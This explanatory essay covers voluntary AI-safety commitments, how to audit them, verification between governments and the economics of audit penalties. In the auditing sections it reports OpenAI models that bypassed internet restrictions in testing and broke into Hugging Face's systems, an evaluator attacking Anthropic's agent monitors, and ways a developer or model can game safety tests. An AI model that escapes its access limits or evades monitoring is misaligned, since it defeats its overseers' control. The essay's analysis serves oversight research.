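### Sixteen AI companies and the White House commitments of 2023

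In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models before release (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do. Model weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

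Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vaguely worded. For example, the companies had promised to "protect children" without specifying from what or how.

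The average score was about 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The average for the security of model weights was very low, at 17 per cent in the abstract, which reports 11 companies on zero, and 23 per cent in the detailed results. The two figures differ because the paper's introduction lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the zeros, while its table of scores gives it full marks.

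The 52 per cent score measures published evidence that the companies kept their promises, so it does not show that they broke half of them. A zero means that the researchers found no such evidence. A company might have guarded its weights well without saying so, and there are decent security reasons for that. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They used only the companies' own disclosures, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

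Some of the scores are also too generous. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but many companies received credit because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies received credit for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to give the government information that was not public.

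The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored them before they signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. Downs and his co-authors raised the same objection about treaties, arguing that parties with little to change keep their promises easily.

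Journalists found the same pattern of literal compliance. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised rewards for outsiders who reported flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered them but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also faulted OpenAI for excluding all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, working from documents up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened its programme in the meantime, or the judges may have applied different standards to the loosely worded commitment.

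### Promising to stop: the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's policy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out the level of risk that the company considered intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

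Roughly ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by about the time of the Paris summit. One of the frameworks was a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which promised to finish it within three months but took about six. The companies that published nothing comparable faced no formal consequences.

The promise to stop when a model crosses a threshold is much harder to check than the promise to publish. Each company sets its own threshold, runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed it, and can change the threshold later, so it rarely has to break the promise.

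Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own before Seoul. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. The revised policy no longer commits it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

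Anthropic limited its promise to pause mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It had also hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and too few had. Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, which is when rivals are close behind, and that Anthropic had removed the promise for just that situation. They also objected that the company judges for itself how far ahead it is.

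Anthropic's argument is sound as far as the incentives go. The company is in the position of Ostrom's herder, who holds back while his neighbour overgrazes. But the same argument could have been made in 2023, and it implies that one company's pledge to pause was never likely to survive a close race. Anthropic did at least make the change publicly, which is more like Canada's open withdrawal from Kyoto than the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. The remedy is also similar to the one Kyoto needed, a commitment that several parties make together and none can rewrite alone.

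### The White House Accord of 2026, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that provides for four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but, as National Law Review explains, it has no legal force.

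The innermost layer is internal controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. It is more specific about dangers than the 2023 commitments were about children, but it sets no limit on how much danger is acceptable.

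The next clause requires an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, so this clause may require little change from them.

Each company should also "partner" with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. This goes beyond the 2023 commitments, which included outside red-teaming but no audit of a company's controls. The assessment is narrower than one of whether the model is safe to release. A company with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed, much as a chemical plant could obtain its certificate without reducing its emissions.

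The outermost layer is a committee of independent directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and should make sure the company deals with any problems. A report that reaches the board is harder for a product manager to suppress. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, and the directors answer to shareholders, who gain from an early release.

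National Law Review lists what is missing from the accord. The accord does not name any auditors, say who qualifies as one, or require them to be independent, so each company can choose and pay its own. It also sets no standard for auditors to test against. Companies need not publish the reports, so the public may have to take their word for the results. The accord has no penalty, and no agency supervises compliance. Neither National Law Review nor Crowell & Moring mentions a deadline for putting the four layers in place or a fund to pay for the audits.

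The accord therefore falls between the two drafts of the invented agreement among six AI developers. Its signatories have promised to bring in an outside reviewer, which the first draft left optional. But they have not paid into a common fund or put down a deposit, and a bad finding leads only to a discussion in the boardroom.

These gaps also make it hard to tell who is keeping the accord. A signatory that hired a demanding auditor in October could look the same from outside as one that did nothing, since neither has to announce anything. The follow-up that Crowell & Moring described on 26 October came mostly from people other than the signatories. Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and should finish around the start of February 2027. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many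 of the same elements.

The signatories did promise to meet regularly and develop common standards that auditors could eventually test companies against. But Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, the same difficulty that restrained the chemical association. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

### The case for voluntary pledges

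People who defend pledges rarely claim that they are enough. Several who spoke to Transformer in 2024 called the White House commitments a good first step, because companies can adopt a pledge much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and because officials can see early versions of a policy in use. Under a pledge, companies can try different ways of meeting the same commitment, and a multinational can follow one set of practices in several countries. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2023 might well have been out of date by 2025. Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence so far on whether voluntary or compulsory rules for AI work better, so the poor record of pledges does not by itself prove that laws would have done more.

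A pledge can also improve after critics expose its faults. Responsible Care added outside certification after years of criticism. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report crediting his work with Lenox for directly helping the programme achieve its promise. That seems too kind to the programme, given what Vidovic and colleagues later found about emissions. King is more convincing in his general conclusion that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, together with a clear and impartial check on compliance.

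The best argument for pledges is that they can lead to laws. The accord's signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and legislators will find it easier to require audits if six large companies have already endorsed the idea. Some American states have started to legislate on AI audits.

A pledge can also delay a law. One scholar who studied the chemical association's confidential papers concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation. The AI companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. In October 2026, Congress was still considering a bill.

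## Write commitments an auditor can test

Promises like "robust internal controls" are at the centre of the White House Accord. A company can claim to have such controls even if its only safety control is one engineer who reads logs once a week. An auditor may disagree but can't show that the company broke its promise, because the wording sets no standard to test against.

Developers' safety policies give them similar room. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind providing for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promising them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, likewise thinks outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims in "appropriate contexts". A developer could satisfy all of this wording without ever letting an outsider in, because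 it decides what is appropriate. A law can have the same problem. Illinois now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year, but how much the audit can establish depends on how precisely the developer wrote its framework.

### Turning the phrase into a clause

The six developers in the invented agreement could replace "robust internal controls" with five provisions. All the figures are invented too.

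1. Object: the clause covers every model that completes at least 20 of the joint body's 100 cyberattack tasks with its safeguards switched off, including models that only the developer's own staff use.
2. Threshold: with the safeguards on, no more than 2 per cent of attempts at such tasks may succeed.
3. Date: the developer runs the test in the 30 days before release, or before anyone outside the test team uses the model. It repeats the test within 14 days of any change on an agreed list, such as further training, a new tool or a loosened safeguard.
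4. Evidence: the developer keeps the tested version, its settings and the complete logs for five years, in storage where nobody can alter them. A missing log counts as a failed test.
5. Doubtful cases: if none of 100 attempts succeeds, the model passes, and if six or more succeed, it fails. Anything in between sends it to a second team for 1,000 fresh attempts, of which no more than 20 may succeed. Nobody may release the model in the meantime.

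The clause has to cover internal models because a developer could otherwise test only its public chatbot and ignore a stronger model it uses in-house. In 2026, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A clause limited to released products would not have covered those models.

The rule for doubtful cases is there because the result of a short test depends partly on luck. Suppose the clause failed any model that let through more than two attempts in 100. A model with a true rate of 4 per cent, twice the limit, would still pass 23 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail 8 per cent of the time. Under the rule above, the worse model passes the first round less than 2 per cent of the time. In the longer test, each kind of error happens less than once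 in 500 tests. However, the better model has to take the longer test about 63 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. But one trick for getting round a safeguard may work on dozens of tasks, so the longer test would be less reliable than calculated. Varying the tasks and the methods of attack would help.

### A developer can pass the test and defeat its purpose

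The more exact a test is, the easier it is to game. A developer could train its safeguards to recognise the joint body's tasks while leaving similar attacks unblocked, or hold a model's score at 19 so that the clause never applies. The certified chemical plants had every management practice on the list, but their emissions did not noticeably improve.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake, called an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. This can happen in four ways. The auditor may examine the safest product and miss a version with fewer safeguards made for one customer. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat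 carries out the same work in small steps as part of a larger program. The public service may be well protected while the model weights are easy to steal.

Secret test material makes cheating harder. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, keeps some of its tasks secret and compares a model's results on them with those on other tasks. A much lower score on the secret tasks suggests that the model has learned the other tasks. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't see which tasks to work on. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own measures and leave time for unstructured attempts to break the system, since a fixed procedure finds only the faults its designers expected.

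The agreement should also state the purpose of the test, which in the invented case is to keep strangers from getting help with serious cyberattacks. Auditors could then report a developer that passes the test but defeats its purpose, and the parties could revise the test. But a developer that passes the test shouldn't lose its deposit for defeating the purpose, because that would bring back the vagueness the clause was meant to remove. Some evasion will therefore go unpunished until the parties change the wording. They will need to change it often anyway, because AI capabilities can change within months, while standards usually take years to revise.

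### What the auditor needs to see

Most outside evaluators of AI have worked through an API, a connection that lets them send a model questions and read its answers. This access can show what a model does in a test, but not whether the company also keeps a more dangerous version or whether managers overruled the safety team. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

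Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models and the systems around them, its computing hardware and its decision-making. The auditors would read incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of how the company used its computing power. They would also interview staff, who may describe undocumented corner-cutting. If a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

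An audit finding should name the model version, safeguards and kind of use it applies to, and a material change to any of these should suspend the finding until someone has reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the model's behaviour automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material, so the invented clause relies on a list.

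Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts at deeper access. They call these embedded assessments because the evaluators work inside the company much as employees do. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

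Both visits produced information that an API could not have provided, but neither came close to examining the whole company. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Unlike a promise of "access", those terms would be testable if they were written into an agreement.

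### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks on one model and an auditor who spent two years inside the company can both report that they found no problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be hidden | Cost and readiness |
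|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal documents about one system | The system showed no glaring problems | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, logs, decision records and staff | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
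| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, record and employee | The company has made no large undisclosed training run, and its main safety claims are very likely true | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

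Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. The two embedded assessments fit neither level exactly. They went deeper than AAL-1 usually does, but took far less time than the months AAL-2 requires.

The two highest levels are out of reach mainly because an auditor would have to prove that nothing is missing. The auditor would also have to notice changes as they happen, and do all this without exposing the company's secrets. Somebody can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either act could matter more than everything in the files. Accounting for all of a company's computing power could help rule out a large secret model, but the methods for proving what a chip has been doing are still at the research stage. Rewards for whistleblowers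 could also help, and they need no new technology. The 2027 dates assume that significant investment begins soon, and Brundage and colleagues call them uncertain.

The levels show a drafter which promises are worth making. At AAL-2, an auditor can confirm that a developer ran the test in the invented clause and waited for the result. A promise never to train a secret model needs at least AAL-3, so for now an auditor could not confirm it. The six developers already pay $60 million a year between them and could afford several million for audits of each company, so money is not the obstacle.

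### AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluator

An auditor with full access is of little use if the developer can edit the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, addressed this in 2025 with AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Under AEF-1, evaluators identify themselves and choose their own methods. They disclose the scope of their work, the limits on their access, any restrictions on publication and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their payment may not depend on the result.

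SecureBio says it follows the standard, which it helped write, by testing versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if somebody got past them. If the access was inadequate, SecureBio says so in its public report. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they cannot have results removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes anything, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

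AEF-1 covers how evaluators work but doesn't set how safe a model must be, so an evaluation can meet the standard and find that the model is dangerous. An agreement could adopt AEF-1 for its auditors' working conditions but would still need its own safety threshold. The standard is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator who doesn't insist on them.

### What governments can check about each other

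Governments have stronger reasons than companies to cheat and to keep inspectors out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which AI treaties governments could verify at once and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that a country can spread the training of a large model across many small data centres, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that treaties may have to cover secret military work.

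Harack and colleagues thought governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a joint project. Governments could also verify agreements to share AI chips or knowledge about risks, if the sender accepts some danger of misuse. They could not yet verify rules about what a data centre may compute, but Harack and colleagues expect that to become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. A joint system for detecting AI emergencies may also be possible by then. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

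Rules for data centres are hard to verify because one government cannot reliably see what another's chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the problem into parts, the easiest of which is finding the chips. Inspectors could start now by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, new chips could report their location by responding to servers around the world, since the delay in each response shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its responses.

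Inspectors could track what the chips are doing by accounting for the hours they run. In a hypothetical data centre, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 remain unexplained, so a forbidden training run that needs a million chip-hours cannot have taken place there that month. But ten such data centres would leave 2 million unexplained hours in total, enough for two forbidden runs if the country can spread the training across sites. This is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

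Confirming the declared work is harder than adding up the hours. Inspectors could repeat a sample of it in a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets, but building one would be, in Scher and Thiergart's words, "a tall order". A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have an outside link fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would probably require only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each chip, in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

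Interviews and whistleblower protections are available now and can cover almost any kind of claim. For example, a defector exposed the Soviet weapons programme.

The two reports seem to disagree about how much governments could do today. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, while Harack and colleagues rule out data-centre rules for now. Much of the difference comes from how much access each assumes. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and use inspectors walking through data centres in place of technology that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments would accept even where they use AI for secret work. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they describe need years of research first. That research cannot start until somebody pays for it.

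### Access can expose secrets

Developers object that an auditor with full access could leak model weights and training methods, which are among their most valuable property. Governments have the same worry about military systems, and American officials gave a similar reason for rejecting inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters of access also take the risk seriously. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation and proposes shared categories of access.

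A developer could let auditors read sensitive material only on its own premises and equipment. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is safer than giving evaluators remote access. On-site access stops auditors copying files, but they will still remember what they read, and they may come across secrets unrelated to the audit. A contract can stop them joining a competitor for a year or two, but qualified people are scarce, so long restrictions would leave too few auditors.

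Another way to protect confidential material is to use a "clean team", as companies do in mergers. This small group reads the confidential files and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An audit body could also divide the material, so that one person studies the weights and another the security records. But auditors would then be more likely to miss a danger that appears only when the parts are combined. To prevent that, a lead auditor would have to see enough of each part, and would then know many of the secrets.

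The developer could instead publish only the auditor's conclusions and give its board the full report. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor, since they could not examine the evidence. Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, a company proves a statement about its data without revealing the data. The method still needs too much computing power to be practical at scale. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested a different method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluation runs inside a sealed part of a chip, where neither side can see the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests had so far covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

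All these replies are weaker between rival states. A company can sue an auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a government has little recourse once a foreign inspector has taken a military secret home. Export controls may also forbid showing the material to foreigners. Harack and colleagues propose equipment that would report only the agreed facts, and a data centre that both sides had inspected and could use for confidential checks. Until these exist, a treaty would probably have to exempt military data centres, and a government that wanted to cheat could do its forbidden training there.

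## Set audit rates and penalties so that keeping the agreement pays

Once auditors can test a commitment, the parties have to decide how often to send them and how heavily to penalize a breach. The usual method comes from the American economist Gary Becker. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968, treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. A person does it if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and money. Offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, but need not differ in their basic motives.

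Suppose a breach brings a gain g, auditors catch and penalise the cheat with probability p, and the penalty is F. The cheat keeps g and loses pF on average, so cheating is unprofitable if pF is greater than g.

Auditors also make mistakes, so an honest party faces the same penalty with some smaller probability q. Honesty therefore reduces a party's expected penalty by only (p − q)F. For that to exceed the gain from cheating, F must be greater than g/(p − q). The same condition applied to Ostrom's herders. With a gain of 1 and a fine of 2, the two probabilities had to differ by more than one half.

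In the invented agreement among six AI developers, suppose that a developer gains a net $2 billion a year by secretly skipping the cyberattack tests, counting what it saves on testing and spends on concealment. Each year, the joint body has a 40 per cent chance of catching and penalising a cheat and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly penalising an honest developer. The penalty, F, must then exceed $2 billion divided by 0.38, or about $5.3 billion. A drafter who ignored false findings would set F at $5 billion. On average, a cheat would then break even while an honest developer would lose $100 million a year, so cheating would still be the better choice.

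With a penalty of $5.3 billion, an honest developer would lose an average of about $105 million a year to mistaken penalties, more than ten times its $10 million fee. In most years it would lose nothing, but occasionally it would lose the full $5.3 billion, a risk its lawyers will notice before it signs. If all six developers are honest and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrongly penalized is 11 per cent in any year and 70 per cent over ten years.

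### More audits do not protect honest members, but better ones do

The 40 and 2 per cent depend on how often the joint body audits developers and how accurate its audits are. For example, these figures would result if it audited each developer in half of all years, chosen at random, and its audits caught 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly condemned 4 per cent of honest developers.

If it audited everyone every year, the two probabilities would double to 80 and 4 per cent, and the lowest penalty that deters would halve to $2.6 billion. An honest developer would still expect to lose $105 million a year, because it would face twice as many mistaken penalties of half the size. This expected loss is the same at any audit rate, provided the parties set the penalty at the minimum that deters. But more frequent audits make each mistaken penalty smaller, which matters to a company that could not survive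 a very large one.

More accurate findings lower the expected loss. Suppose an appeal panel overturns half of the false findings and mistakenly frees one guilty developer in twenty. With audits in half of all years, the yearly chance of penalizing a guilty developer (p) falls to 38 per cent, and the chance of penalizing an honest one (q) falls to 1 per cent. The minimum penalty rises slightly, to $5.4 billion, but the honest developer's expected loss drops from $105 million to $54 million. So an appeal can be worth having even if it sometimes lets a cheat go. A panel that freed half of the guilty as well as half of the innocent would be useless, because the penalty would have to double and the expected loss would return to $105 million.

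Because audits cost money and raising a penalty does not, Becker showed that if offenders care only about averages, the cheapest policy is to catch hardly anyone and punish those few enormously. The joint body could audit each developer once in 20 years, on average, and set the penalty at $53 billion. Few companies could pay that, and a panel that knows its auditors make mistakes would hesitate to ruin a company. Becker observed that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction, and noted one drawback, that judges and juries may refuse to convict.

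In Becker's model, raising the chance of conviction by a tenth deters people who like risk more than raising the penalty by a tenth does. The reverse is true of cautious people. Judges and police often say that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, which in this model holds only for people who like risk. An established developer with a lot to lose is probably cautious, but one that is falling behind and needs a breakthrough may be more willing to take risks. Because a drafter can't know in advance which kind of developer will be tempted to cheat, it seems unwise to rely on a huge penalty and rare audits.

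### Joining has to be worth it too

A company that never signs the agreement can't be penalised under it, however good the auditors are. For this reason, *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) separates participation from compliance. A state decides whether to join at the start, but decides whether to comply every day, and a state that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until somebody notices. Harstad concludes that compliance can be harder to secure than participation. If the probability of detection is 40 per cent a year, a cheat in the invented agreement has a 22 per cent chance of going undetected for three years.

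Let M be what an honest member gains each year compared with staying out, after paying its fee and the costs of testing and delay, but before counting mistaken penalties. It might include customers who prefer members or a market that only members may enter. The restraint of rivals counts only if the rivals would give it up when this developer left, since otherwise an outsider enjoys it too. Joining pays if M is greater than qF. The penalty therefore has a ceiling as well as a floor:

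g/(p − q) < F < M/q

If M is $500 million in the invented agreement, the penalty must be between $5.3 billion and $25 billion. The table shows how this range changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. All figures in the table are invented.

| Assumption changed | Lowest penalty that deters cheating | Highest penalty an honest developer accepts | Honest developer's expected yearly loss at the lowest penalty |
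|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.3 billion | $25 billion | $105 million |
| Detection falls to 20% | $11.1 billion | $25 billion | $222 million |
| Detection rises to 80% | $2.6 billion | $25 billion | $51 million |
| False findings rise to 10% | $6.7 billion | $5 billion | $667 million |
| Gain from cheating is $5 billion | $13.2 billion | $25 billion | $263 million |
| Membership is worth only $100 million | $5.3 billion | $5 billion | $105 million |

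In two of the rows no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating also drives honest developers away. In those cases, negotiators need more accurate auditors or a more valuable membership before they can set a penalty that works.

A larger penalty discourages both cheating and joining. Catching more cheats strengthens the incentive to comply without discouraging honest developers from joining, as long as the audits don't also produce more false findings against them. Reducing false findings encourages both compliance and joining, so it is often the best use of additional money. One way to do this is to fund a second team for doubtful test results, as the invented clause does.

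The parties can also reduce the gain from cheating by asking less of each other. A developer that must delay a release by two weeks gains less by cheating than one that must delay by six months. Harstad also reviews models in which "modesty may pay" because shallower commitments attract more members. Downs and his co-authors would reply that an agreement can become so modest that it changes nothing.

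### When the members pay for the audits

Members have to pay for the monitoring that determines how likely violations are to be detected. In *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements with Costly Monitoring for Compliance* (2009), McEvoy and Stranlund use a model to work out how high the detection probability must be and how the cost of monitoring affects membership.

In the made-up treaty from earlier, cutting pollution costs a country 10 and each country's cut is worth 3 to every country. A member that secretly fails to cut saves 10 but loses the 3 that its own cut would have brought it, so it gains 7. If the treaty allows a fine of at most 14, members need a one-in-two chance of an audit to cancel that gain. If each unit of the fee that every member pays adds one-sixth to the chance of an audit, the fee is 3. The general formula for the fee is (c − b)/(αf), where c is the cost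 of a cut, b is its benefit to each country, f is the fine and α is the amount that one unit of the fee adds to the chance of an audit. A larger fine means a smaller fee, so McEvoy and Stranlund have the members set the fine as high as they are allowed to.

This fee raised the number of members the treaty needs from four to five, because the extra member's cut is needed to cover the cost of auditing. If only four countries share the pollution, they will have a treaty only if enforcement is free.

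In the model, costly enforcement can produce a larger total gain than free enforcement because it leads more countries to join. If ten countries share the pollution and enforcement is free, four join and the total gain is 80. If enforcement costs 3 per member, five join and the total is 85. Each member nets 2 in both cases. The whole increase goes to the outsiders, who benefit from the fifth member's pollution cut without paying anything. With eight countries or fewer, the cost of the audits outweighs the benefit of the extra member.

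Auditing costs more when auditors make mistakes. If they miss 30 per cent of the cheats they examine and wrongly condemn 20 per cent of the honest members, a fine deters half as well as it would without errors. The fee therefore doubles to 6, which is enough to audit everyone, and the treaty needs six members. If the two error rates add up to 100 per cent or more, no fine deters cheating.

The 2006 version of the model seems to understate this problem. Its formula for the number of members needed includes the higher fee but leaves out the fines wrongly charged to honest members. In the example, these fines average 2.8 per member, which would raise that number from six to seven unless the treaty returned the money to its members. The model also assumes that all countries are identical, which does not hold for six AI developers of very different sizes.

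### Students cheated even when cheating did not pay

Two years after the working paper, Stranlund and McEvoy tested its main prediction with two other economists in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008). They put students into groups of ten. Each student could join an agreement to produce one unit of a good that cost the producer 7 and was worth 3 to everyone in the group. The students changed groups after each of 13 rounds so nobody could build a reputation.

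In one version of the model, every member produced automatically, and the agreement needed three members. In another, members could join and secretly not produce. They faced an 80 per cent chance of an audit and a fine of 6 if caught, and enforcement reduced each member's earnings by a further 8.08. By the model's arithmetic, this agreement needed six members.

Agreements formed in 96 per cent of rounds in the first version and only 54 per cent in the second. The second version's agreements were indeed larger, averaging 6.7 members against 4.3. But 32 per cent of their members cheated, even though the expected penalty of 4.8 exceeded the gain of 4 from cheating. Average production was 2.5 units, below both the predicted 6 and the 4.1 produced when no enforcement was needed. McEvoy and colleagues wrote that the results "flatly reject" their hypothesis.

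To separate the effects of cost and cheating, the experimenters ran a third version without cheating but raised the cost of production by 8.08, so that the agreement again needed six members. Agreements formed in 62 per cent of these rounds, about the same share as in the version with audits. The high cost and the large number of members needed were therefore enough to stop many agreements from forming, and cheating then reduced what the remaining ones produced.

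In the last version, the audits stayed the same but the agreement took effect only if all ten players joined. Agreements formed in 88 per cent of rounds, and production rose to 6.3 units. About 29 per cent of members still cheated. Players may have joined more readily because nobody could profit by staying out. The six developers could likewise make their agreement binding only once all six had signed, although any one of them could then hold out for better terms.

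The amount of cheating is less alarming than it looks, because the players had little money to gain by being honest. Ten experimental dollars were worth one American dollar, so honesty left a player better off by an average of eight cents a round. A company with billions at stake would presumably calculate more carefully than these students did. Still, nearly a third of members cheated even though the penalty was a fifth higher than the model required. In the invented agreement, a penalty a fifth above the minimum would be $6.3 billion. The parties would be wise to set it well above that, since the ceiling is $25 billion.

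### Will people pay for an enforcer in advance?

The experimenters in that study subtracted the cost of enforcement from the players' earnings, so the study does not show whether people would choose to pay for enforcement. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi had tested that in 1986. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) calls his study the first experiment on public goods with punishment. His participants decided whether to pay into a punishment fund before they decided how much to contribute to a joint project. Contributions to the project rose markedly when this kind of punishment was possible. In most later experiments, players instead punished each other individually after seeing who cheated.

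Sigmund and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare two ways of punishing free-riders. Players copy whoever earns most. They can stay out and collect a modest fixed income, join a shared project and contribute, or join and take a share without contributing. Contributors can also pay in advance into a fund that fines free-riders, or pay later to punish them directly.

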